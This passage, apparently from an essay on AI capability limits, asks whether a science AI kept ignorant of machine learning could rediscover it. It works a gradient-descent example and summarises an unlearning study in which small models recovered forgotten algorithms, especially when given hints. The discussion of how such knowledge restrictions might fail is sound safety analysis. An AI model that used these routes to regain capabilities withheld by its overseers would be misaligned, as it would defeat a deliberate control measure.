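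If ignorance of machine learning has effects like those of ignorance of medicine, it would most impair a science AI's abilities in the closest fields, statistics and numerical optimization, which it needs to judge noise, fit rate laws and plan experiments. The comparison is only suggestive, because medicine and biology share a large vocabulary, while machine learning and statistics share methods.

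This evidence is also more about factual knowledge than practical skill. The Livermore agent shows that a model with general training in data analysis can apply that skill to dyes, but this is weak evidence about whether practice with dyes would teach an AI to train a language model. A fair test would be to take two copies of a model that lacks machine-learning knowledge, have one run many small campaigns, and then ask both to repair a faulty neural-network training run.

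### Could the AI rediscover the basics?

An AI that knows enough statistics and calculus for chemistry could probably work out the central idea of neural-network training. The idea is to measure the error, find out which way it slopes and take a small step downhill:

new *w* = old *w* − η × slope

where *w* is an adjustable number and η sets the size of the step. Suppose a chemist expects a signal to follow *y* = *wx* and has measured a signal of 2 at *x* = 1 and 4 at *x* = 2. With *w* = 0, the squared errors add up to 20, and the slope of this total is −20. If η is 0.05, one step moves *w* to 1 and reduces the total to 5. The next step moves *w* to 1.5 and reduces it to 1.25, and the steps continue towards the right answer of 2.

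Training a neural network repeats this step for many more weights, using the chain rule from first-year calculus to calculate the slopes. Chemistry software looks for the stable shape of a molecule in a very similar way, by moving the atoms in the direction of the forces on them, which lowers the energy. An AI that understands this calculation would only have to replace the atomic positions with weights and the energy with prediction error.

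Experiments on other algorithms suggest that rediscovery is realistic for simple ideas and much harder for complicated ones. In *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) made three small language models forget 20 classic computer science algorithms, none from machine learning. They gave the models problems that called for the forgotten algorithm, with a Python interpreter and feedback on failed attempts.

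Without hints, 11 of the 20 algorithms were recovered by at least one model. One was Dijkstra's method for finding the shortest route through a network. The two models that reason at length before answering recovered it in 56% and 88% of attempts. No model recovered the other nine, which included Strassen's fast method for multiplying matrices. No model recovered any of the six algorithms with the highest difficulty ratings.

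These results may overstate what a model with no prior knowledge of the method could do, because the unlearning was incomplete and some solutions may have been recalled from training. The prompts also stated how fast the solution had to be, which revealed that a fast method existed. However, the models had only 4 to 12 billion parameters, and a frontier model might do considerably better.

Hints made a large difference. With a step-by-step description in plain language, the same two models solved all 20 problems at least once, and one used Strassen's method successfully in 88% of attempts. A science AI would find such hints in the methods section of almost any paper on self-driving laboratories.

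The know-how for training frontier models is different because much of it comes from expensive trial and error. Nobody can derive from statistics which mixture of text works best, or which network design keeps improving with a thousand times more computing power. An AI without that know-how would have to repeat many of the experiments, which would require a very large computer.
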